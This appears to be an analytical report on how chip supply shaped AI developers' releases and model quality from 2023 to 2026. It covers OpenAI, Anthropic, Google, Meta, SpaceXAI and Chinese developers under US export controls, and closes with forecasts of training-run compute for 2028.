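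OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, but at first only to developers and ChatGPT subscribers who paid $200 a month. TechSpot (2025) reported that OpenAI had planned to include subscribers on the $20 plan. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025), Sam Altman wrote, "We've been growing a lot and are out of GPUs." He said OpenAI would add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and extend access then.

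OpenAI planned to make $20 subscribers wait only about a week for GPT-4.5. Developers didn't have to wait because they paid for each token, and GPT-4.5 cost them 30 times as much as the earlier GPT-4o for input and 15 times as much for output. Those prices kept demand down without a queue. Subscribers paid a flat monthly fee however much they used the model, so OpenAI had to limit their access instead.

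The shortage had a more lasting effect on developers. OpenAI warned in *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) that it might not keep offering them the model, because it had to balance current products "with building future models". Ammon News reported that OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4.5 from developers for that reason. The withdrawal shifted compute from customers to research, though paying ChatGPT users kept the model.

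### The closing of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video generator, six months after launching the Sora app. Altman said the company needed to concentrate its compute and product work on the next generation of AI, adding, "It's always about compute" (TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*). OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's chips to a new model, code-named Spud, before it announced the closure.

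Sora was also struggling. Its downloads had fallen by 45 per cent by January, and OpenAI faced stronger competition from Anthropic and Google in other products (Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026)). *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora was losing about $1 million a day and that its daily users had dropped to less than half their peak of around one million.

Sora's losses suggest that closing it freed only a small part of OpenAI's compute. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI had committed to spend on compute in 2026. Sora's compute bill may have been larger than its losses, since it had some revenue, and Axios describes its use of compute as significant. But the bill would have to have been many times larger than the losses to make up much of OpenAI's compute spending.

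Another reason Brockman gave was that Sora used a different kind of model from the GPT series. Developing both took separate research as well as separate chips. OpenAI kept its image generator, which is based on GPT technology. The shortage probably made OpenAI less willing to support a weak product, but Sora might have closed even if chips had been plentiful.

### Two reasons for holding back Claude Mythos

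In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, then its most powerful model. One reason Anthropic gave for caution was that the model was "very expensive for us to serve", and it promised to make it "much more efficient before any general release", The Decoder reported. The other reason it gave was that Mythos was far ahead of other models at hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to begin with a small group of customers.

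Anthropic officially presented Mythos Preview in April but decided against general release. The only reason it gave was the model's "large increase in capabilities", which it cited in the technical report. It offered the model to selected organisations to use in defending their software. Some people suspected that Anthropic lacked the chips for a wider release, given its outages and usage limits.

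On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the general public. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in those safeguards. Fable 5 blocks risky requests about hacking or biology and usually passes them to a weaker model. But Anthropic had also gained chips by renting Colossus 1 a month earlier, and it charged less than half as much for Fable 5 as for Mythos Preview, which suggests that the new model was cheaper to run. The safeguards, extra chips and lower costs all arrived at about the same time, so we can't tell from the release date which mattered most.

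Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5 and at the same price, but with fewer safeguards and only to approved organisations. If the two models cost about the same to run, the danger of hacking can explain why only Mythos 5 was restricted, but a chip shortage can't.

Anthropic limited access to Fable 5 because it lacked capacity. It included the model in subscriptions at first but planned to remove it after two weeks and restore it once capacity allowed, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). In July, Anthropic began charging subscribers separately for the model. When Fable 5.2 came out, customers on the cheaper Pro plan still had to pay extra for Fable models, and those on the Max plan could use only half their weekly allowance on them, according to Anthropic's support page.

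Anthropic seems to have kept Mythos from the public mainly because of the model's hacking ability. A company worried only about cost could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone at a high enough price, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Even without the concern about hacking, the cost of serving Mythos would probably have delayed a general release.

### Do more chips bring faster releases?

If developers trained models of the same size every time, more chips would shorten each run, and new models would appear more often. The gaps between major models, based on the companies' announcements, only partly support this. The gaps are counted from GPT-4 in March 2023, Gemini 1 in December 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024.

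| Developer | Models compared | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra | 29 months | About 13 months |
| Google | Gemini 1, Gemini 2, Gemini 3 | 12 months | 11 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3, Claude 4, Claude Fable 5 | 14 months | 13 months |

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, and the second gap between its major releases was less than half as long as the first. But this comparison depends on which models count as major. With GPT-4.5 included, the gaps are 23 months, then 5, then about 13, so the longer of the two waits after GPT-4.5 came when OpenAI had the most chips. Google's and Anthropic's gaps hardly changed, although Google received most of its TPU capacity in 2024 and 2025.

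Anthropic's releases in 2026 fit the claim even less well. The company presented Mythos Preview two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 two months after that, all while it was short of chips. Fable 5.1 came 12 weeks later, on 1 September, when Anthropic had more capacity. These dates show that a company can release models quickly during a severe shortage, but three gaps at one company can't show that more chips slow releases down.

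One explanation is that developers use extra chips to train larger models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has usually increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number version of GPT. A company whose computing capacity quadruples every year takes 3.3 years to grow it 100-fold, so if it always waited for such a jump, it would release a major model about that often. GPT-5 was an exception. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which may help explain why it came out only five months later.

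Much of the work also comes after the main run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4.5 in about September 2024 and released it about five months later, in late February 2025. Some of that time goes to further training, which more chips can speed up, and some to safety testing and preparing the product. Four times as many chips might have cut a four-month run to one month, but they would have shortened the later work by much less.

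Smaller updates make the gaps even harder to interpret. A developer can train one large base model and then improve it several times with reinforcement learning and other training. For its cost estimate, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o1, each needed 1 to 30 per cent as much compute as their base model. A company can therefore release several such models without waiting for a larger cluster. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 at programming and office work and kept the same base price.

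Governments and competitors also affect when models are released. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, US export controls forced the company to withdraw access to Mythos 5 for a time, and it later restored access for a set of American organisations. Competition usually leads developers to release sooner, since a developer that waits for a better model may lose customers to a rival that has already released one.

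## Whether developers with more chips build better models

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much, but by October 2026 it was slightly ahead of OpenAI in a leading independent ranking of AI models. Meta had more than four-fifths as much compute as Anthropic but no model in the top six.

Comparisons between developers' compute and the quality of their models are rough because outsiders have to estimate how much compute each developer uses. A large part of that compute is also used to serve customers rather than to produce new models.

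### How Epoch AI made its estimates

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates in millions of H100e, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 5.7 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Over 0.10 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | – |
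| SpaceXAI | – | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | – |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses indirect evidence such as electrical power and spending. For OpenAI, it starts with the 1.9 gigawatts of power that the company disclosed and assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips as Nvidia was selling at the time. The mix affects the estimate because a megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or about 480 GB200s with the computing power of 1,210 H100 equivalents (H100e). OpenAI's fleet averaged roughly 890 H100e per megawatt. As a check, Epoch AI calculated how many chips OpenAI could have been renting by the end of the year, given its $16.3 billion cloud bill. The result was 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate from power.

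Anthropic's figure is less certain because it starts from a rival's estimate, the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo to investors. Epoch AI multiplied this by 865 H100e per megawatt, slightly less than it used for OpenAI, because about half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips.

An estimate based on spending is lower. Anthropic's cloud bill was $6.8 billion, or 42 per cent of OpenAI's, and 42 per cent of OpenAI's compute would be 0.73 million H100e. A total that low seems unlikely, because the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e by itself. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

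The estimates for DeepMind and Meta depend on how their parent companies divide their chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks 3.4 million of those were running and that 46 per cent of the running total served DeepMind, though that share could be from 32 to 67 per cent. Epoch AI describes its corresponding guess for Meta, just over half, as "vibe-sy". The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because the company kept most of its chips at two well-studied sites in Memphis.

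### Compute and the late-2026 rankings

The firm Artificial Analysis scores AI models on nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In its ranking of 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, and Google had the sixth.

The rank correlation between the developers' compute and the quality of their models is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on whether Meta or SpaceXAI has the better model. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders are identical, and 0 would mean they are unrelated. Five developers in random order would match at least that well 12 to 18 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that compute helps, but five developers are too few to establish it.

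Which developer comes first also depends on the ranking. Arena, a website where people vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote them, ranked Google first in mid-November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,526 and its Gemini 4 Argon 1,522, according to 金融界. A four-point gap means people would prefer the first model about 50.6 per cent of the time, so Arena treats the two as tied. Anthropic kept its position in Arena's ranking of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps.

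Epoch AI's estimates are also ten months older than the October ranking. A chip fleet that quadruples every year triples in ten months, and developers didn't all grow at the same rate. Forecasts cited by Epoch AI predicted that Anthropic would have almost as much compute as OpenAI by the end of 2026, so Anthropic may have made its autumn models with nearly as much compute as OpenAI used.

In July, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of Anthropic's new capacity had not arrived by then, so Anthropic seems to have taken the lead while it still had less compute.

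### How large Anthropic's handicap was

Total compute exaggerates Anthropic's disadvantage because OpenAI had far more users to serve. OpenAI used half of its compute for research in 2025, or roughly 900,000 H100e. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. If that share was 60 per cent, for example, Anthropic had about 710,000 H100e for research, and OpenAI had 1.2 or 1.3 times as much.

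Under the Chinchilla scaling law, an advantage of 1.25 times the training compute reduces a model's error above the irreducible minimum by only about 3 per cent. Anthropic could have offset that with slightly better training data or methods, or by concentrating on the coding and office tasks that account for half of Artificial Analysis's index.

DeepMind's third place is harder to explain by compute. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind may have had the equivalent of around a million H100 chips for research alone, which would be more than OpenAI had. It also had Google's money and in-house chips. But the evidence for Epoch AI's estimate is weak, because it was inferred partly from an item in Google's accounts that also includes legal costs and philanthropy.

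### Meta's search for staff

Meta's results fell short of its hardware. In 2024 it trained Llama 3 405B with about twice as much compute as GPT-4, and late that year it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which it used for Llama 4. Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April 2025.

Meta responded by hiring people. Epoch AI reports that Meta spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and offered very high pay to researchers at other laboratories. Mark Zuckerberg also promised the new team "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Meta had 100,000 H100s in one cluster and evidently did not think chips were its main problem.

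The hiring may still lead to a better model, since new staff need time to plan and train one. Meta also uses about half its chips to recommend posts and advertisements, so its laboratory never had all the compute the company bought.

### SpaceXAI and the 11 per cent figure

SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five, so its absence from the top six is roughly what one would expect if model quality simply tracked compute. But it also seems to have used its chips poorly. Its utilisation was about 11 per cent in early 2026, according to an internal memo described by The Information. A researcher at a rival called this "appallingly low", but said most competitors struggled to get above 40 per cent.

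The Information's 11 per cent figure is for a fleet of about 500,000 GPUs. Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic rented, had only about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*, so the figure must cover all of xAI's chips. Parekh and others have applied it to Colossus 1, but nobody has published a separate figure for that site.

A chip that is running a job but spends most of its time waiting for data also lowers the figure, so 11 per cent doesn't mean that the other 89 per cent of the chips were idle. In *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, Mujtaba contrasts the figure with 43 to 46 per cent at Meta and Google. Those numbers are close to what Meta achieved while training Llama 3 405B, but SpaceXAI's may be an average that includes quiet periods between experiments, which would make the comparison unfair.

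One explanation for the low figure is that Colossus 1 mixes several kinds of chip. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that this made it unsuitable for training the company's Grok models. In a synchronised run, the fast chips may have to wait for the slow ones. But slowing all 30,000 GB200s to the speed of an H100 would waste only about 16 per cent of the site's capacity, reducing utilisation from 40 per cent to about 34. Most of the shortfall must therefore have come from software, failures or a lack of work.

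If SpaceXAI's chips averaged 11 per cent utilisation and 40 per cent is normal, its 615,000 H100e did as much useful work as 169,000 would have done at another company. That is a tenth of OpenAI's compute instead of a third. The 11 per cent figure comes from one memo covering a few weeks, but it shows how misleading chip counts can be.

### Inflection's early H100s

Inflection, a start-up founded in 2022, had some of the first large batches of H100s, and they helped it build good models. It released Inflection-2 in November 2023 and said it had trained the model on 5,000 H100s with about 10²⁵ FLOP. Four months later it announced Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to GPT-4's performance with 40 per cent of the training compute. Very few companies could match GPT-4 at the time.

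Less than two weeks after that announcement, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license the models. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users but no obvious way to pay for the next, much larger cluster. Early access to chips had allowed Inflection to catch up technically within two years, but the company couldn't keep up without paying customers.

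### Good models also attract money for chips

Inflection's trouble points to the problem of reverse causation in any comparison of compute and model quality. A developer with a good model earns more and raises more money, which it can spend on chips. Compute and quality would then rise together even if extra chips did nothing to improve the models.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer gaining compute because its models were good. It had about half as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024. Its coding models then became popular, and as its revenue soared it reportedly doubled its compute spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, according to Epoch AI. Google and Amazon also promised to invest up to $65 billion more between them. A comparison of developers only at the end of 2026 could therefore mislead, because it would show Anthropic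 near the top in both compute and quality without showing that the good models came first.

This problem is smaller for developers that didn't depend on revenue from their models to get chips. Google and Meta pay for theirs mostly with advertising revenue, but Google's models are among the best and Meta's are not, so these two cases are weak evidence about whether more chips lead to better models. OpenAI's early history supports the view that they do, since it had Microsoft's supercomputer long before ChatGPT earned anything.

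Chips probably help a developer build a good model, and a good model probably brings in money for more chips. This loop can widen a small early lead, whether that lead came from hardware, staff or luck.

### US controls on chips for China

Chinese developers provide a better test because the US government limited their access to chips regardless of how good their models were. The test is still imperfect because they also differ from American developers in funding and staff.

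The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by selling the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to cover the H800. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences.

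Policy has since both loosened and tightened. In January 2026 BIS began judging licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In May it confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

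Under these rules, Chinese companies could still use advanced chips by renting them from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to prevent this. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or certain other countries.

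Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and added up over all the chips. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per H100

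12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the same figure of about 15,800 for one H100. In 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 6 per cent of the training compute of Llama 3 405B, so the threshold is low enough to affect anyone trying to train a large model. The rule counts connected data centres together, so a company can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work over several of them.

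Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, with an exception for US companies if the exporter reports the shipments.

One weakness is an exemption for systems that recommend products or posts, because these systems run on the same chips as language models. A Chinese social media company with exempt chips abroad might be tempted to switch them to language models, as Meta did with H100s. BIS would have to find out what the chips were calculating, which is much harder than counting them.

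### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, two years into the controls. Its technical report says that training took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $5.6 million.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was:

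6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the GPU-hours Meta used for Llama 3 405B, and reported that V3 scored higher on most tests. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and wrote its own code to work around the slow links between its H800 chips.

DeepSeek said that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, though many people took it to be the cost of developing the model. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs accounted for 10 to 23 per cent of research compute spending. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the compute for the whole project would have cost $25 million to $56 million, excluding salaries.

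DeepSeek also had many more chips than it used for this run. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the controls began. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including the weaker versions made for China. DeepSeek had fewer chips than OpenAI but far more than most start-ups, partly because its parent had ordered early.

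### What Chinese developers say about chips

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026, several leaders of Chinese technology companies played down China's chances of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would leapfrog OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. He said that serving customers took most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

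A Huawei executive was more optimistic in 2025, claiming, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the US restrictions. Huawei has an interest in saying this because it sells chips to the developers who were complaining. Developers also have an interest in blaming a shortage for weaker models, but Lin's complaint is specific and matches what happened at American companies that ran short of chips.

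Developers' choice of hardware is better evidence than either side's statements. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* looked at the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Many leading Chinese developers had trained on Nvidia chips. Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only notable laboratory whose published documents recorded training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Others may have used Ascend without disclosing it, as press reports have claimed about DeepSeek.

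In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few years, partly because the programming tools for Chinese chips are "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". It thinks they can still train on Chinese chips, but at a higher cost.

Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question.

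### The size of the gap in 2026

Chinese companies owned 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This was about a million H100 equivalents, less than Anthropic alone was using. The total excludes smuggled chips and any that the companies rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without better information, such as information from cloud companies about their customers.

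The gap in capacity between the largest Chinese and American sites is even wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100e in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, roughly half as many as OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, which is much slower growth than at the leading American developers.

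The main obstacle is how much Huawei can produce. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing speed from each gigabyte, so its chips provide about 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much speed from each gigabyte, for about 100 times the total computing power.

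The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than one might expect from these figures. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model in Artificial Analysis's October ranking, with 46 points. It was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 but only four behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It came twelfth on Arena's list for building web pages. Chinese companies did better in video, where ByteDance and Alibaba had models in sixth, seventh and eighth place.

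Even the 12-point gap depends on which tests are used. On the previous version of the index, the best model with openly available parameters, like Kimi's, was only three points behind the leader. Most of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. Some Chinese models may have scored well on the old tests partly because the questions were public. But Google's best model was eight points behind on the new version, so harder tests may simply have spread out all the models' scores.

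### Whether scarcity helped or hurt Chinese developers

Many people think the export controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become efficient. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects limited access to chips with the spread of efficient open models, and notes that Chinese chips have begun to power some training runs as well as inference. DeepSeek's code for the H800's slow chip-to-chip links is a good example, since a company with unrestricted H100s would have had less reason to write it.

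However, chip scarcity doesn't explain all of DeepSeek-V3's efficiency. Google had published mixture-of-experts models years earlier without a shortage of chips, because the design saves money for any developer. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers could use them on far larger clusters, and an efficiency gain that both sides use doesn't close the gap between them.

The opposite view is that scarcity still holds Chinese developers back. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China's shortage will get worse because demand for compute is growing faster than Huawei can expand. It opposes selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China and estimates that three million of them would give China more compute than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. The essay argues for keeping the controls, but its view of Huawei's output is similar to Epoch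 AI's.

The second view fits the evidence better. Chinese developers say they lack chips and still prefer Nvidia's when they can get them, and their best models trail the leaders. But the restrictions have lowered the quality of their models less than a 10- or 20-fold gap in hardware might suggest. One reason is that better methods spread quickly. Another may be distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Parekh lists distillation, smuggled chips and remote access among the routes that the United States has been trying to close. A developer that relies on distillation can stay close behind the leaders but would have trouble passing them.

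The test isn't clean either, because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad until November 2026. If the United States enforces the new rule, their models from late 2027 will show more clearly what they can do without those chips.

### Statistical studies of training compute

Researchers have also compared large numbers of models to avoid relying on a handful of companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and estimated how test scores depended on training compute, release date and developer. The release date accounts for methods that everyone learns over time, and the developer accounts for whatever one company does better than the rest.

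Among the best models, training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. Below the frontier, good methods mattered more, because they let some companies reach a given score with a much smaller model. Two models from the same developer could also differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they used training compute.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that within a family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama, ability rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But some families were more capable than others trained with the same amount of compute.

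In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, though growth in compute contributed more to progress. If methods kept improving at that rate, OpenAI's 1.5-fold advantage in total compute over Anthropic at the end of 2025 was equivalent to less than five months of progress in methods, and Anthropic could have offset it by discovering a few useful techniques first.

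These studies can't separate the effects of data and staff, because companies keep their training data secret and no one has a good measure of a research team's skill. The studies therefore include both in the developer's overall effect. Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of what goes into a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training, including letting a model do more calculation before it answers. This work also needs chips, but the usual estimates of training compute may miss it.

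Compute can explain most of the differences among 809 models and still be a poor guide to which of five leading developers is best, because those five have fairly similar amounts. Suppose developers typically differ in skill by a factor of three, so that one gets as much from its chips as another would from three times as many. The share of the differences in quality that compute explains depends on the squared logarithms of the factors by which compute and skill vary. In a large sample where training compute typically varies by a factor of 30, compute would explain about 90 per cent. Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers typically vary by a factor of only 1.5, so among them compute would explain about 12 per cent.

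## What chip supply implies for forecasts of training compute

Forecasters often estimate the size of future training runs by starting with the output of chip factories. They work out how much compute the world will have, how much of it one developer will control, and how much of that the developer will put into a single run. With world compute counted in H100e, the calculation is:

training compute = world compute × developer's share × share used in one run × peak FLOP/s of an H100 × utilisation × seconds

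Only world compute can keep growing indefinitely. The two shares and utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent, and training for more than about nine months is probably wasteful. The limit on run length matters because increases in it have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI.

### How fast the world's compute is growing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, when sales of the H100 took off. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant, and they may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not reported any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

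This estimate covers only new chips, and the total stock grows at a different rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, which implies that makers sold about 13 million that year. The table extends these figures, assuming that yearly sales grow 2.5-fold.

| Year | Sold in the year, million H100e | Total sold by year-end | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
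| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0 times |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7 times |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6 times |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5 times |

The total grew so fast in 2025 because it started small. Makers sold twice as much compute that year as in all earlier years together. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold, close to the table's figure for 2026.

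If sales stayed at 33 million H100e a year after 2026, the total stock would still grow 1.6-fold in 2027 and 1.4-fold in 2028. A slowdown in production therefore takes a few years to have its full effect on the stock.

Faster chips provide much of the growth in computing power. Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer ones were faster. The table's figures depend on a similar improvement across the industry. On JPMorgan's shipment forecasts, the average chip would have to improve from about 2 H100e in 2026 to 3.6 in 2027. That is a large jump for one year, and it depends on Rubin arriving on time.

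These totals differ from compute in use because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips customers have received, whether or not they are running, and doesn't subtract retired chips. Ignoring retirements adds little error while sales grow this fast. If chips last five years and sales grow 2.5-fold a year, only about 1 per cent of all the compute ever sold is too old to use. If sales grew by 30 per cent a year, that share would eventually reach 27 per cent.

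### A worked example for 2028

Suppose a leading developer starts a large training run in April 2028. If chips take three months to install, those sold by the end of 2027 will be running by then. The middle column below is a reasonable central case, and the other columns show how far each assumption could plausibly vary.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World compute, million H100e | 87 | 137 | 180 |
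| Developer's share | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Share used in one run | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Utilisation, including stops | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Length of run | 90 days | 120 days | 180 days |
| Training compute, FLOP | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |

In the central case, the developer has about 20.5 million H100e and uses 5.1 million of them for the run:

5.1 million × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 10.4 million seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

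That is about 480 times the training compute of Llama 3 405B, assuming 16-bit arithmetic. A developer that trained entirely with 8-bit numbers could do up to twice as much computation.

The developer's share is based on OpenAI, which used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Twelve gigawatts of GB200s would be about 14.5 million H100e, or 11 per cent of the projected total, and newer chips would raise that share.

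The share of compute used in one training run is harder to choose. The estimate of 20 to 50 per cent for GPT-4.5 is a useful guide, but serving customers has since taken up a larger part of OpenAI's compute.

The high case is about 70 times the low one. World compute accounts for only a factor of two in that gap, and the share used in one run accounts for a factor of five. A forecaster could therefore predict chip output perfectly and still be badly wrong about the largest training run, because the developer decides how to divide its chips.

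Other estimates are close to the central case. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 such runs each month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the site could do about 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 120 days. A LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a 2028 model, about 15 times its figure for the largest models of 2026.

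The close agreement is partly luck, because the assumptions can vary so much. The LessWrong post also forecasts that the 2028 model will have less than a quarter of the training data it would need. A developer might then have enough chips for the run but gain less from it than scaling laws suggest.

### How long leading developers can outgrow supply

A developer can increase its compute faster than the world total only by taking a larger share of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI illustrated this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it gave a combined share of 20 per cent, at the top of its estimated range. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, their share after t years is:

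share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share doubles when (4 ÷ 3)^t = 2, which takes about 2.4 years. It doubles again to 80 per cent after 4.8 years and would pass 100 per cent after 5.6, so the trend cannot last that long.

The result depends heavily on the two growth rates. Threefold global growth was a fair assumption in May, but 2.5-fold fits the October estimate better.

| Growth of the two developers | Growth of the world | Share reaches 40% | Share reaches 80% |
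|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 3 times a year | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 3 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |

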